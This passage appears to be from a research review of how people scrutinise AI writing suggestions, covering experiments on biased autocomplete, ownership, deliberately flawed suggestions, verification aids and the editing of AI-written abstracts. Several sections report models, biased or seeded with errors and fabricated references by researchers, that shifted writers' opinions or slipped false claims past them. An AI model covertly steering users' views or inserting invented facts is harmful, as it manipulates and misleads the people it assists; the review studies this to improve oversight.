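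Those odds overstate the assistant's influence if it suggested loneliness because the writer was already about to bring it up. That possibility can't explain the differences between the two assisted groups, because Jakesch and colleagues assigned the assistants in an experiment. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction and bullying, and people with the favourable one wrote more about global connections. The researchers who did the new analysis describe it as not strictly causal.

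Throughout the interviews, participants said they were in control because they could reject or change anything. One had drifted from a neutral position and was comfortable with that because they could always take the text back. This is a problem for experiments that treat feeling in control as a sign of good judgement. Lou and colleagues found that people felt more in control where they edited selectively, but people also felt in control while a biased assistant was choosing their topics.

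### Influence on people who accept nothing

In a survey after the writing task, Jakesch and colleagues also found that the opinions of the assistant's users had shifted. Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues extended this work to several political and social issues in experiments published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. According to Science News Explores' *Sneaky*, more than 2,500 people wrote short essays on questions such as whether schools should use standardised tests or felons should be allowed to vote. Some wrote without help, and others received suggestions from a model that the researchers had biased towards one answer.

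People who saw the biased suggestions reported attitudes closer to the position those suggestions favored. Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* adds that this was true even of people who used none of the suggested text. The article gives the direction of the shift but not its size, so it does not show whether people changed their minds or only shifted their views slightly.

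The experimenters also tested whether people would have shifted as far after only reading the arguments. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that the suggestions had a stronger effect than arguments written in advance. The researchers' explanation, as Digital Watch summarises it, is that people end up writing the biased view themselves, and expressing a view can change what a person believes. This explanation can't be literally true of people who used none of the suggested words, but they may have taken up the suggested ideas in their own words. Some participants in *Reactive Writers* did so, including some who set out to argue against a suggestion and so ended up writing about the model's topic.

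The researchers told some participants about the bias before they wrote and others afterwards, but attitudes shifted anyway. A general notice in an editor that AI can make mistakes may be no more effective. But a warning that the model is biased does not identify which sentence to distrust, so this result provides little evidence about warnings attached to a particular edit.

These experiments show that any measure based on acceptance, including discrimination, can miss some of the influence of suggestions, because an author who rejects every flawed suggestion may still have absorbed something from them. It is hard to judge how far this applies to research writing. A person who has never thought much about standardised testing can easily shift her opinion, whereas a researcher's data constrain what she can say about her results. The researcher has more freedom in an introduction or discussion,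 where she decides which earlier work matters and what the results might mean.

### What ownership does and does not indicate

Many studies of writing interfaces measure psychological ownership, the feeling that a text is one's own. Ownership might lead to better checking, because people take more care over work they feel responsible for. In these experiments, researchers mostly assume this link and do not test it.

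Zhang, Bu and Dhillon (2026), in *Who Owns the Text?*, studied ownership when AI help was fairly limited. They asked 176 online participants to write three professional texts of at least 200 words: an email without AI, a project proposal with AI suggestions, and a cover letter with suggestions from "Emma", a model acting as a style coach. Suggestions appeared only when the writer clicked a button, were at most one sentence long, and stayed grey until the writer accepted them.

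Even so, average ownership on a seven-point scale was 1.03 points lower for the proposal and 0.85 points lower for the cover letter than for the email. Perceived workload fell by about 0.9 points. Writers made fewer edits, and around 30% of the finished text came from the model. The share was 31% in the social media experiment, where suggestions appeared without being requested, but the tasks and models were too different for a real comparison. Quality ratings were slightly lower for the proposal (by 0.28 points) and not significantly different for the cover letter. Each kind of help was tested on a different kind of text, so some of these differences may reflect how people feel about proposals and cover letters.

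Another part of the experiment avoids that problem. The researchers randomly chose half the participants to supply a sample of their own writing for the model to imitate. These participants felt 0.43 points more ownership than the others and took about five percentage points more of their text from the model. Two human raters and a language model judged their texts to be no better.

In this experiment, people's sense of ownership rose with the amount of AI text they accepted, whereas in the experiment by Lou and colleagues it rose when people pasted less. Ownership is therefore weak evidence of scrutiny. Zhang and colleagues found that in several drafts the generic suggestions were more confident than the surrounding text supported, and that writers could still accept them because they read well. The same thing happens in a paper when "reduced" replaces "tended to have fewer". Suggestions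 that imitate an author's style might even make such flaws harder to notice, because she may otherwise spot an overconfident phrase when it doesn't sound like her.

*Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (Joshi and Vogel, 2026) reviews an experiment relevant to the difference between pasting and clicking. Lehmann and colleagues found that people felt more ownership of a text when they integrated AI suggestions manually than when the software inserted them automatically. The paper also cites a finding by Dhillon and colleagues that paragraph-length suggestions reduced ownership more than single sentences did.

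Students in the AnchoredAI experiment transferred their chat text by hand, yet they felt less ownership of it than of the text they revised with comments. This complicates the first result, which seems to favour chat revision, in which the author transfers every change herself. Pasting a whole essay involves almost no decisions about wording. Manual integration probably increases ownership when a writer has to choose words and fit them into her own sentence. If so, a writer who can apply a patch only in full misses the choices she would make when pasting part of a suggestion, but she can make them by refining the patch.

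Joshi and Vogel tested a related idea by adding work earlier, when a person asks for text. In their experiment, 29 people wrote prompts from which a model generated short stories. In two of the three conditions, anyone who submitted a short prompt had to hold down a button for up to a minute or move a slider up and down many times. People wrote longer prompts in these conditions and felt more ownership of the stories. The condition without these tasks always came first, so practice may explain part of the increase. In a second experiment with 30 people, AI-generated ideas for expanding the prompt made prompts longer still but did not increase ownership further.

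Interviews suggest that who wrote the first version also affects writers' sense of ownership. Reza and colleagues found that writers felt AI encroached on their ownership when it inserted or overwrote text directly, but optional suggestions did not bother them. In *PeerPen* (2026), a study of people writing mental health support messages, one participant who wrote a response first and then asked for help strengthening it felt most secure in their ownership. Several participants who edited text the system supplied described themselves as proofreaders. People interviewed for *From Use to Oversight* (2026) likewise connected ownership with having their own ideas in the text and doing the writing themselves.

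Research authors are in a more comfortable position than proofreaders because they are revising their own drafts, but they don't necessarily check suggestions better. They may be less likely to expect mistakes.

### Where a patch fits

The results for comments and completions are compatible because the writers started from different places and received different things.

| Kind of help | What the writer already has | What the model supplies | Who starts it |
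|---|---|---|---|
| Anchored comments (Lou and colleagues) | A complete essay | Advice about particular words | The writer |
| Chat (Lou and colleagues) | A complete essay | A long reply, often with rewritten text | The writer |
| Inline completion (*Reactive Writers*) | An unfinished thought | The next words | The software |
| Inline completion on request (Zhang and colleagues) | An unfinished draft | The next sentence | The writer |
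| Patch | A finished sentence | A replacement for it | Usually the writer |

Completions and comments also differ in which response is easier for the writer. Accepting a completion is easier than rejecting it, because a writer who rejects it still has to think of a sentence. With a comment, doing nothing is easier, because the sentence already exists and acting on the comment takes work. This difference may explain much of the contrast between the two sets of results, even if people judged equally carefully in both.

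An author can accept or reject a patch easily, without writing anything. She can compare the model's wording with her own, and if she asked for the edit, it has not interrupted a thought. These conditions are better for judgement than those in *Reactive Writers*. But she doesn't have to compose the change herself, as the students often did with comments, and she may feel that she should accept it because she asked for it. Her scrutiny would probably fall between that of the participants in *Reactive Writers* and that of the students. This is an inference from experiments on other tools, none of which compared patches with chat or counted the errors that reached the finished text.

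The participants also differed from researchers writing papers. They were students revising strangers' test essays, or online workers paid to write opinions and cover letters. None had to defend the text to a reviewer, and few of the tasks included facts that a suggestion could misstate. In the experiment with written justifications, by contrast, Tao and colleagues knew which suggestions were flawed and could count how many the students accepted.

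Lou and colleagues may already have enough data to estimate discrimination roughly. Their add-in saved each essay every ten seconds. If it also stored the comments, expert graders could mark each one as sound or flawed, then check whether the student acted on it. With 14.5 comments per task and 22 students doing two tasks each, there would be about 640 comments to grade. If 5% were flawed, the estimate of how often students followed flawed advice would rest on about 32 comments. Its margin of error would be up to 17 percentage points, or more if some students were consistently more careful than others.

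## Experiments with deliberately flawed suggestions

Tao and colleagues directly measured how well students could tell flawed suggestions from sound ones by giving them a mix of both as they revised their own academic writing. But the students made their choices in a survey form, so the experiment is better evidence of how people judge suggestions than of how they use an editor.

### Eight suggestions, half of them flawed

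The students were taking an upper-level data science course at an American university. They had 20 minutes to write a short proposal that took a side in a debate about teaching methods and explained how educational data could test their position. The drafts averaged 359 words, and 46% of the students in the main comparison said they had used AI while drafting. GPT-4.1, a language model from OpenAI, then produced eight suggestions for each draft, one sound and one flawed on each of four subjects, in the same order for everyone.

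| Subject | Sound suggestion | Flawed suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | Accurate and relevant support for the hypothesis | An invented or misapplied theory with fictitious references |
| Data | Useful details about data collection | An irrelevant data source |
| Analysis | A feasible improvement to the method | A logically wrong interpretation of possible results |
| Writing | A fix for a real problem of clarity, organisation or grammar | A structure unsuited to a proposal, with the hypothesis after a long background |

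One of the researchers checked a random tenth of the feedback and found that 147 of the 152 suggestions were as intended. The other five were supposed to be sound but were not, and one of them proposed an incompatible analysis. A few of the students who rejected "sound" advice were therefore probably right to do so.

All eight suggestions appeared together, with a note that AI content can include mistakes. The researchers randomly divided the students into three groups. In one, 65 students accepted or rejected each suggestion. In another, 64 students did the same but also had to write a brief reason for every decision. The remaining 62 students first chose whether to accept all, reject all or accept some of the suggestions. The model then rewrote each draft to include the suggestions its author had accepted.

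Students who only clicked accepted 81% of the sound suggestions and 65% of the flawed ones, a gap of 16 percentage points. Those who wrote reasons accepted 86% of the sound suggestions and 41% of the flawed ones, a gap of 45 points. When students wrote reasons, acceptance fell significantly for each of the four flawed suggestions and did not change significantly for any of the sound ones.

The benefit is therefore fairly secure, but it is less clear from the experiment whether writing reasons also makes people reject good advice. Writing reasons multiplied the odds of accepting a sound suggestion by an estimated 1.5 (95% interval 0.74 to 3.0), so it could still modestly reduce acceptance of sound suggestions.

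Some of the gain came from students who would otherwise have accepted everything. Of the 65 students who did not have to write reasons, 20 accepted all eight suggestions, compared with 10 of the 64 who did. Among the remaining students, those who did not write reasons accepted about 49% of the flawed suggestions and 73% of the sound ones, while those who did accepted about 30% and 83%. The gap between the two rates therefore doubled, from roughly 25 percentage points to just over 50. This comparison is imperfect because some of the remaining students who wrote reasons would probably have accepted everything if they had only had to click. Still, it suggests that writing reasons did more than reduce the number of students who accepted everything, and also helped others distinguish flawed suggestions from sound ones.

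It probably mattered that students had to write a reason whether they accepted or rejected a suggestion, so they couldn't avoid writing by accepting. In the emissions experiment by Beck and colleagues, only rejecting a figure took extra work, and people rejected fewer figures.

### Accepting everything, one decision at a time

In the result most relevant to in-editor revision, 30.8% of students who wrote no reasons accepted all eight suggestions when they had to decide on each one separately, compared with 32.3% when they had a batch choice. Tao and colleagues had expected separate decisions to make students less likely to accept everything. They conclude that a design can add clicks without adding deliberation, and that asking for a reason is what helped.

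The timings support them. Students who accepted all eight suggestions one at a time took a median of 53 seconds in total, or less than seven seconds per suggestion, compared with 121 seconds for the rest of that group. Lou and colleagues argued that separate comments give writers natural points to pause and evaluate, but three in ten of these students apparently made little use of the eight they had.

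But the comparison between the two groups is imprecise. The difference is 1.5 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 16 points, so the results are consistent with a batch choice raising wholesale acceptance by as much as 18 points or lowering it by as much as 15. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 31% to 21%, the researchers would have needed about 300 students in each group.

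A configuration error also affected the batch group. Students who chose to accept some of the suggestions should then have been able to pick several, but the form let them pick only one. Their initial choice is still valid, so the error does not affect the 32.3%. However, the researchers do not know which suggestions these students would have picked, and could not calculate discrimination for this group. Students who start from a batch choice might sort the suggestions better or worse than students who decide item by item, even if equal numbers in each group accept everything.

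None of the students used patches in an editor either. They approved a piece of advice, such as adding a theory, and the model wrote the sentences afterwards. An author reviewing a patch sees the proposed words before she decides, so she might catch a flaw that a description would have hidden, or smooth wording might persuade her to accept the edit. The batch choice also encouraged blanket acceptance less than a lone "Accept all" button would, because it gave the other two options equal prominence.

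The experiment shows that having people decide on each suggestion separately is not enough to make everyone judge the suggestions. It does not show whether a diff in the manuscript would work better than a list, or whether a batch button makes the problem worse.

### What the students' reasons were like

Many of the students' written reasons had little substance. The most common theme among reasons for accepting flawed suggestions was a vague endorsement, such as "worth adding" or "it's reasonable". Other students applied a general rule, for example that extra evidence is always good, without considering whether the suggested evidence suited their proposal. When the suggested structure was unsuitable, some repeated the benefits stated in the suggestion, such as better flow. Some students rejected all four flawed suggestions with the same words, "Not really necessary". They count as having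 rejected every flaw, although they may have given the suggestions very little thought.

The fabricated theory is the most relevant case for research writing, because a false reference can enter a paper unnoticed. Only 14 of the 64 students rejected it and mentioned a factual error. Some of the 14 had tried to verify the theory or its source, and one said that "the journal name itself sounds fabricated". Others knew enough about learning to see that the claim contradicted established findings, or said they would need to look into it before accepting it.

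A larger group of 24 students said that the theory contradicted their argument or was irrelevant to it. Eighteen of them gave no other reason. One asked why a proposal should include evidence against its own side. This reasoning led to the right decision here, but it would also lead a student to reject a genuine study that she ought to discuss, and presumably to accept a fabricated theory that supported her position.

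The experiment's measure of discrimination therefore overstates how well the students understood the flaws. They did better with the invalid inference, where 22 students identified the faulty logic. They could find that flaw by thinking about the suggestion, whereas recognizing the fabricated theory required a search or knowledge they might not have had. Tao and colleagues point out that written reasons may therefore mostly help people who are already well prepared. They couldn't test this because the activity was anonymous and they hadn't measured what the students knew beforehand.

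Authors revising a paper in their own field know the literature, so they should be more likely to recognise an invented theory. They may not have this advantage when they borrow a method from another discipline.

Knowing how a writing tool works seems to be a poor substitute for knowing the subject. In *From Use to Oversight*, 48 people with little experience of AI writing assistants wrote cover letters with inline completion. The researchers planted spelling or grammar errors in the suggestions at a fixed rate. Half the participants watched a video on how to use the assistant, and half watched one that also explained how it worked. The second group found the assistant easier to use, but their letters contained more grammatical errors, and they tended to accept more of the flawed suggestions. The researchers suggest that understanding the system made them trust it too much.

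A pilot with eight people had found the opposite. Errors appeared in 11% of the suggestions accepted by people who had heard the explanation and in 22% of those accepted by people who had not. The main experiment had groups of 24, so its result is better evidence than the pilot's, but it needs repeating too.

### The price of a written reason

Among students who did not accept everything, the median decision time was 296.6 seconds with reasons and 120.5 seconds without. The difference is about three minutes, or 22 seconds per suggestion.

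Whether the reasons are worth the extra time depends on how many suggestions are flawed. In the experiment, where half the suggestions were flawed, three extra minutes of work stopped about one flaw per student. Suppose instead that an author receives 100 suggestions, 5 of them flawed. If reasons cut her acceptance of flawed suggestions by the same 24 percentage points, they would stop about 1.2 flaws and take her some 37 minutes, or about half an hour per flaw. Under the checking-cost model set out earlier, the reasons would be worthwhile only if stopping a flaw were worth more than about 30 minutes of her time.

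Tao and colleagues say that their absolute acceptance rates do not apply to ordinary use, because they planted far more flaws than current models produce. The 24-point effect may not apply either, because an author who has written 60 reasons and found only two flaws might well be giving perfunctory reasons such as "fine".

Longer reasons would take more work to write. The researchers cite a report that some Australian university teachers ask students to keep a "decision log", with 50 to 75 words on each piece of AI output. At that length, reasons for 100 suggestions would total 5,000 to 7,500 words, about as long as many research papers.

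An editor could require reasons only where a mistake would matter. If 20 of the 100 suggestions changed what the paper claims and contained four of the five flaws, giving reasons for those 20 would take about seven minutes and stop roughly one flaw. But something has to sort the suggestions first, and a model doing the sorting can also make mistakes.

Students who wrote reasons also spent much longer on the task, and they might have done as well if they had simply had to wait. Asking for reasons may also have hinted that something was wrong with the suggestions. Tao and colleagues doubt that suspicion alone explains the result, since a merely suspicious student would have rejected more of the sound suggestions too. This is a fair argument against general distrust, but it does not rule out the effect of time. They propose a further experiment in which a control group writes something equally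 long that involves no evaluation. If those students distinguished sound suggestions from flawed ones just as well, a timer could replace the written reasons.

### Cheaper checks: warn, verify and audit

In *Beyond the Chat*, Laban, Vig and colleagues (2023) tried to make edits easier to check rather than require writers to check more. Their editor, InkSync, used GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, to suggest changes inside the document. Each suggestion worked like a software patch, with a diff showing what would change, but writers could also accept all the edits from one chat reply at once.

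In the researchers' first study, 52 people customised sales emails for a fictional travel agency. Each person used three of six interfaces, for five minutes each. Two of the six differed mainly in where the suggestions went. In one, the model answered in a chat panel and the writer had to transfer any changes by hand, while in the other, the same kind of conversation produced edits that the writer could apply in the document.

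| Average | Chat, manual transfer | Chat with edits in the document |
|---|---|---|
| Errors and informal phrases left in the email | 12.8 | 11.6 |
| Customised recommendations added | 4.3 | 5.5 |
| "Easy to integrate" (out of 5) | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| "In control of the editing process" (out of 5) | 3.9 | 4.3 |

This study comes close to directly comparing chat revision with in-editor revision. People edited faster when they could apply the edits directly, and they liked that version better. The differences in errors and recommendations were not statistically significant, so there is no clear sign that the resulting emails were better or worse. The edits contained no deliberately planted flaws, so the study doesn't measure how well people judged them.

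Major factual errors, such as recommending a permanently closed zoo, still appeared in 14.8% of the emails written with any conversational interface and in 6% of those written without one. The researchers treat these figures as minimums because they relied partly on software to find the errors.

They then built a three-step process. In the **warn** step, the model labels each of its edits by whether it adds new information, and the editor displays a notice beside the ones that do. In the **verify** step, the writer clicks a button beside such an edit to get search queries that open in a web browser. In the **audit** step, someone reviews the finished document with all AI text highlighted and marks each piece as verified, incorrect or uncertain.

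For the second study, the researchers instructed the model to put subtle factual errors into about half its edits. Thirty-five people customised emails about Madagascar, Jordan and Malaysia, destinations the researchers had chosen as unfamiliar. Each person edited one email without help in checking and one with the warnings and search queries, then audited an email that a participant had edited.

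Without help, people accepted an average of 2.3 of the 3.0 inaccurate edits they saw. With help, they accepted 1.7 of 3.1. The share of inaccurate edits they kept out of the email rose from 23.4% to 43.5%. When an audit followed, people kept out or detected 73% of the errors. This implies that the auditors caught about half of the errors that the editors had let through.

(The paper's introduction says that verification reduced the number of inaccurate edits accepted by 44%. In fact, 44% is the share people kept out with help. The number they accepted fell by about a quarter.)

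Each verification took 44 seconds on average, and people made about two per email. They therefore spent roughly a minute and a half checking each email and let in 0.6 fewer errors, or about two and a half minutes per error kept out. Written reasons took a similar amount of time, about three minutes per flaw kept out, in an experiment with a similar proportion of flaws. Both methods take more time per flaw when flaws are rarer.

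Laban and colleagues report how many accurate edits the model suggested, but their results table does not show how many of these people accepted. We therefore do not know how well people told accurate edits from inaccurate ones, and the warnings may have made them warier of both. If everyone edited the unassisted email first, as the description suggests, some of the improvement may have come from practice or from having noticed earlier errors. People rated the accuracy of the system's information at only 3.2 out of 5, so they had some idea that it was unreliable, but even with help they accepted more than half of the inaccurate edits.

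Research papers would be a harder test. A web search can establish whether a zoo is open, but not how the doctors in an unpublished study chose their patients' doses. That information is in the author's own records, and a link to the methods section would be the useful aid.

The warning might not appear at all. The researchers' own judgments matched 97.5% of the 200 model labels they checked, but the model had instructions not to flag an edit that only rephrases a fact already in the document. A change from "tended to have fewer relapses" to "reduced relapses" looks very much like rephrasing. An editor that warned about every new reference but not about this change could give the author false confidence, as the prescribing software did when it failed to flag a dangerous prescription. A useful warning for research writing would have to detect strengthened claims as well as new facts.

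The audit is easier to transfer. A co-author could review all the AI text in a finished manuscript without having watched the author accept it, if the editor had recorded where each change came from. In the InkSync study, the audit seems to have helped at least as much as the assistance during editing, perhaps because the auditor had no other task.

### Where forced reflection comes from

The idea of making people think before they accept an AI's advice comes from medicine, where hospitals use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to interrupt hasty judgments. Psychologists call these cognitive forcing functions. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) applied them to AI advice in an experiment with 199 online workers.

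The workers looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that was lower. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient to remove 75% of the time. In the ordinary designs, its suggestion and an explanation appeared at once. The three forcing designs delayed them in different ways:

- People had to click a button to see the suggestion.
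- People made their own choice first, then saw the suggestion and could change their minds.
- People waited 30 seconds while a message said that the AI was processing the image.

When the AI picked the wrong ingredient to remove, people followed it 64% of the time with the ordinary designs and 48% of the time with the forcing designs. They chose the right ingredient 8% and 27% of the time, respectively. People without AI chose correctly in 49% of the same cases, so wrong advice lowered accuracy considerably even with the forcing designs. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another.

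Across all the meals, however, people were about as accurate with forced reflection as with the ordinary designs, identifying the right ingredient 57% of the time compared with 56%. A quarter of the advice was wrong, so the improvement on those meals should have raised overall accuracy by nearly five points. It rose by one, which implies that people followed correct advice slightly less often. This trade-off is less favourable than the one Tao and colleagues found with written reasons, although the difference is small enough to be chance.

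None of these experiments required participants to write a reason, and their designs only partly resemble revision. An author who asks for an edit has in one sense made her own choice first, because she has already written the sentence, but she may not have decided what is wrong with it. Editing software could prompt her to name the problem before showing its suggested edit. None of the experiments tested this, but it would be closer to what the workers did when they chose an ingredient before seeing the AI's suggestion.

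Buçinca and colleagues found that people rated designs that forced them to reflect as more complex, and that those who trusted and liked a system more tended to do worse when its advice was wrong. A company that chose its editing interface by user satisfaction could easily reject the one that helps users catch the most errors.

The researchers also asked whether the benefit went mainly to people who enjoy hard thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. When the AI was wrong, those people improved from 2% to 11% at choosing both the right ingredient to remove and the best replacement. The others went from 3% to 6%, which was not a significant change. But both groups improved by similar amounts at choosing the ingredient to remove, so the evidence that the benefit differed between the groups is mixed. Even researchers who usually enjoy hard thinking may not enjoy it after approving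 dozens of edits.

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested forced reflection on 214 people reviewing an AI's plan for carrying out a writing request. A prompt directing them to the assumptions behind the plan reduced overreliance the most, without increasing mental workload. Combining several prompts seemed useless or even harmful. Because participants judged plans rather than edits, the size of the effect is weak evidence about revision. The result suggests, though, that a specific question may work better than a general demand to think. For a suggested edit, the question might be "Does this change what you are claiming?"

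### Tools that leave some of the work to the author

Arnold and Kim would make the effort part of editing, so that the author must make choices to get a revision. Besides the tool that highlights words she might change, they built one that uses predictive text, as on a phone. After requesting a revision, the author writes it herself, at each step picking from a few words or phrases the model proposes or typing her own.

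They illustrate this with a hypothetical editor improving an encyclopedia entry about a book. The model proposes that the book "revolutionized" something, and she picks "presents" instead. It then offers "a revolutionary", "an innovative" and "a groundbreaking". The repeated exaggeration makes her stop and ask what is interesting about the book, so she reads the rest of the entry. An author who saw "reduces" and "is associated with" side by side might likewise stop to think about causation, whereas a finished rewrite would show only one of them.

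This appealing account comes from the tools' designers. Few others have used the tools, and no experiment has counted the flaws that writers miss when using them. Arnold and Kim acknowledge that a writer could still tap the proposed phrases quickly without thinking. They also found both tools unhelpful for larger revisions, because the tools draw attention to one small choice after another. An author might choose every word carefully and still write a paragraph that overstates her results.

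Another prototype leaves the editing process unchanged but shows writers how closely their draft resembles AI text. Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, first studied 47 people who wrote about a short story with and without an AI suggestion to read. With the suggestion, their texts were slightly closer to it in vocabulary, sentence structure and sentiment. The suggestions contained no planted errors, so the study measured how they influenced the writing, not how well participants judged them. The researchers then built the prototype, an editor into which writers paste any AI text they have consulted. As they type, bars beside the draft show how closely it resembles that text.

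Four university students tried the interface while thinking aloud. One worked to make the bars go down, and another saw them jump after pasting in a passage. But a third took the display, which was intended to encourage reflection, as permission to use more AI text: "I could rely more on it from what I'm seeing on the panel." Welzel and Vincent call the interface a "design provocation" and make no strong claims for it.

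Even if a larger trial went well, similarity would be a poor guide to which edits need checking. The bars would hardly move for a one-word edit that turned a correlation into a causal claim, but they would rise for a thorough and accurate rewrite of a clumsy paragraph.

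## Experiments on the editing of scientific abstracts

When people edited computer science abstracts without knowing who wrote them, they changed AI text less than human text. Telling them that a model had written an abstract did not make them change it more. These experiments use real research prose, unlike the studies with travel emails, but they measure how much people changed, which is a poor guide to how carefully they read.

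### Paying people to improve an abstract

In *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, Hazra, Majumder and colleagues (2026) took 45 papers published at leading computer science conferences in 2024. They had GPT-4o, OpenAI's newest model at the time, extract about 1,000 words from the body of each paper and write an abstract from that excerpt. Each paper then had a published abstract and an AI-written one.

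The researchers recruited people with a computing background through Prolific, an online platform for paid studies, and analysed the work of 297. Each participant edited three abstracts, with the excerpt displayed beside the text. The researchers randomly assigned participants to edit either human-written or AI-generated abstracts, and randomly varied whether they were told the source. Participants earned $15, plus another $15 if at least two of three reviewers approved one of their abstracts, chosen at random. The software blocked copying to keep participants from having a chatbot do the editing.

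The 159 reviewers, mostly graduate students, compared each edited abstract with the published one. They did not know whether a person or a model had written the version the participant started from. They scored each edited abstract from 0 (worse) to 100 (better), with 50 meaning equally good, and the researchers counted any score above 50 as an acceptance.

Under that rule, a participant who judged a published abstract good and left it alone would give the reviewers two identical texts, and a reviewer who sensibly scored them as equal would be rejecting the abstract. An unedited AI abstract could still be accepted if reviewers preferred it to the published one. Participants may not have known the exact rule, but it makes acceptance rates for human and AI abstracts hard to compare.

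### Counting changed characters

Hazra and colleagues measured editing by edit distance, the smallest number of characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into another. Changing "may reduce relapses" to "reduces relapses" has a distance of 5, because it deletes four characters ("may" and the space after it) and inserts one (the "s"). Changing "It is worth noting that relapses fell" to "Relapses fell" has a distance of 25. The second edit counts five times as much as the first, even though it only removes padding while the first strengthens a scientific claim.

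Edit distance does not measure reading. A participant who spends ten minutes checking an abstract against the excerpt and finds nothing wrong has an edit distance of zero, the same as one who never reads it.

| Abstract written by | Source | Average edit distance | Accepted by reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Hidden | 310 | 73.0% |
| People | Disclosed | 248 | 73.6% |
| GPT-4o | Hidden | 245 | 70.6% |
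| GPT-4o | Disclosed | 211 | 77.3% |

### Lighter editing of AI text

The researchers estimated that, when the source was hidden, participants edited about 63 fewer characters in AI abstracts than in human ones, or roughly ten words in an abstract of 150 to 200 words. The plain averages in the table differ by 65 characters. Individual participants differed far more than this, with standard deviations above 300 characters in both groups.

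The result is also less certain than it looks. If all 450 abstracts in the comparison were independent, the averages and standard deviations would give a *p*-value of .04, which is what the paper reports for one of its models. But each participant edited three abstracts, and the researchers conclude that most of the variation came from personal editing style. If the correlation between one person's edits were only 0.3, the *p*-value would rise to about .10.

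Participants rated the AI abstracts as slightly more readable (73 out of 100, against 68), and they edited less when they gave a higher rating. This fits the idea that people trust fluent prose. But they gave the ratings after editing, so someone who had changed little may then have decided that the abstract read well. In a separate analysis of the AI abstracts alone, which also took participants' confidence into account, readability did not predict editing.

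Contrary to the overall pattern, participants with doctorates edited the AI abstracts more than the human ones. Hazra and colleagues suggest that academic experience helps people notice the quirks of AI prose, while less experienced writers mistake its fluency for quality. Trust in AI and familiarity with it made little difference.

This finding is the most relevant to research authors, and it is encouraging, but it rests on a small part of the sample because four in five participants were students. Heavier editing also does not show that the doctorate holders found more errors. They may have had firmer views about style, and an experienced academic can easily change 200 characters by replacing one acceptable opening sentence with another.

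### Telling people that a model wrote it

Participants who knew that an abstract came from a model changed 211 characters on average, against 245 for those who did not know, but the difference was not significant (*p* = .176). If all the abstracts are treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 85 fewer characters to 15 more. The experiment therefore provides fairly good evidence against a large increase in editing from an "AI-generated" label.

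(The paper's conclusion says that AI abstracts received more extensive edits when participants knew their source. Its own averages point the other way.)

People who said they would use AI for writing edited the AI abstracts less when they knew the source, while disclosure had little effect on people who would not use it. For human abstracts, disclosure reduced editing from 310 to 248 characters (*p* = .045). The same caution about repeated edits by one person applies here. Participants may have been reluctant to change the work of published experts.

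In short interviews afterwards, some participants described themselves as vigilant. One said, "I still double check anything from AI." Another compared AI to an employee who had to prove themselves before the participant would stop rechecking their work. They may well have checked without finding much to change, but six interviews are too few to tell how common this was.

Reviewers accepted 77.3% of the AI abstracts edited by participants who knew the source and 70.6% of those edited by participants who did not. The difference is only suggestive (*p* = .081). To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size, the researchers would have needed about 670 abstracts per condition, three times as many as they had.

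Their explanation for the difference is also weak. They propose that disclosure changed the amount of editing, and that abstracts with more editing did better with reviewers. But participants who knew the source edited less on average, so if their explanation were right, disclosure should have lowered the acceptance rate. If the improvement is real, it more likely came from the kind of edits people made than from the amount.

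### What the keystrokes add

The experiment's software had recorded every keystroke. In *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Da Silva, Hazra and colleagues (2026) analysed these records to see how people edited. They excluded 22 sessions in which participants seemed to have used AI despite the block on copying, which left 869 logs with about 236,000 edits.

The researchers grouped the edits into bursts, starting a new burst when the person paused for more than two seconds or moved to another part of the text. A clustering program then sorted the bursts by features such as length and the mix of insertions and deletions, and the researchers grouped the resulting clusters into four families. *Expansion* adds text, *pruning* removes it, *substitution* replaces words or phrases in place, and *restructuring* reworks a sentence or more with a mixture of changes.

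Participants with at most a bachelor's degree divided their edits among these families in much the same way whether or not they knew the source. The main exception was that they pruned AI text less when they knew where it came from. Those with a master's degree or higher changed their approach considerably:

| Share of edit bursts, master's degree or higher | Source hidden | Source disclosed | Change (points) |
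|---|---|---|---|
| AI abstracts: restructuring | 38.1% | 22.0% | −16.1 |
| AI abstracts: substitution | 22.5% | 41.3% | +18.8 |
| Human abstracts: restructuring | 25.1% | 36.2% | +11.1 |
| Human abstracts: substitution | 35.6% | 18.0% | −17.7 |

Da Silva and colleagues interpret this as stigma. They think better-educated editors will rework AI text thoroughly only if they don't know AI wrote it. If so, labeling text as AI-written could make oversight shallower, since an author who swaps words within a sentence may never question its claim.

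Other explanations also fit the results. When Hazra and colleagues asked participants how they told AI text from human text, popular answers included word choice, sentence structure and tone. People who learn that a model wrote an abstract may therefore look for words that models often use. In one published example, a participant who knew the source replaced "circumvents" with "overcomes", which makes the sentence plainer but doesn't change its claim.

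Alternatively, substitution may have been the better strategy. In the weakest passages, it raised scores on automatic measures of writing quality more consistently than restructuring, which had little effect. This explanation would fit the slightly higher acceptance rate after disclosure. The group with a master's degree or higher was also small. It supplied 37% of the data, so each of the four conditions had fewer than 30 of these participants.

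### Differences that survived editing

On the same automatic measures, the AI abstracts scored higher than the human ones before editing for agency (making clear who does what) and sentence structure. They scored lower for coherence, which covers how well sentences connect and whether new information comes where readers expect it.

All three differences remained after editing, though they narrowed by between a sixth and a third. Da Silva and colleagues nonetheless conclude that people failed to change them. In the original study, an AI detector still classified about four in five of the edited AI abstracts as AI-generated.

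This doesn't prove poor oversight. Nobody had asked the participants to make AI text resemble human text, and a clear subject at the start of a sentence is no flaw. The lower coherence of the AI abstracts is more likely to be a problem they missed, but the measure relies on signs such as repeated words and whether neighbouring sentences share a subject, so an abstract can score as coherent even if its conclusion doesn't follow from its results.

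### When a model does the editing

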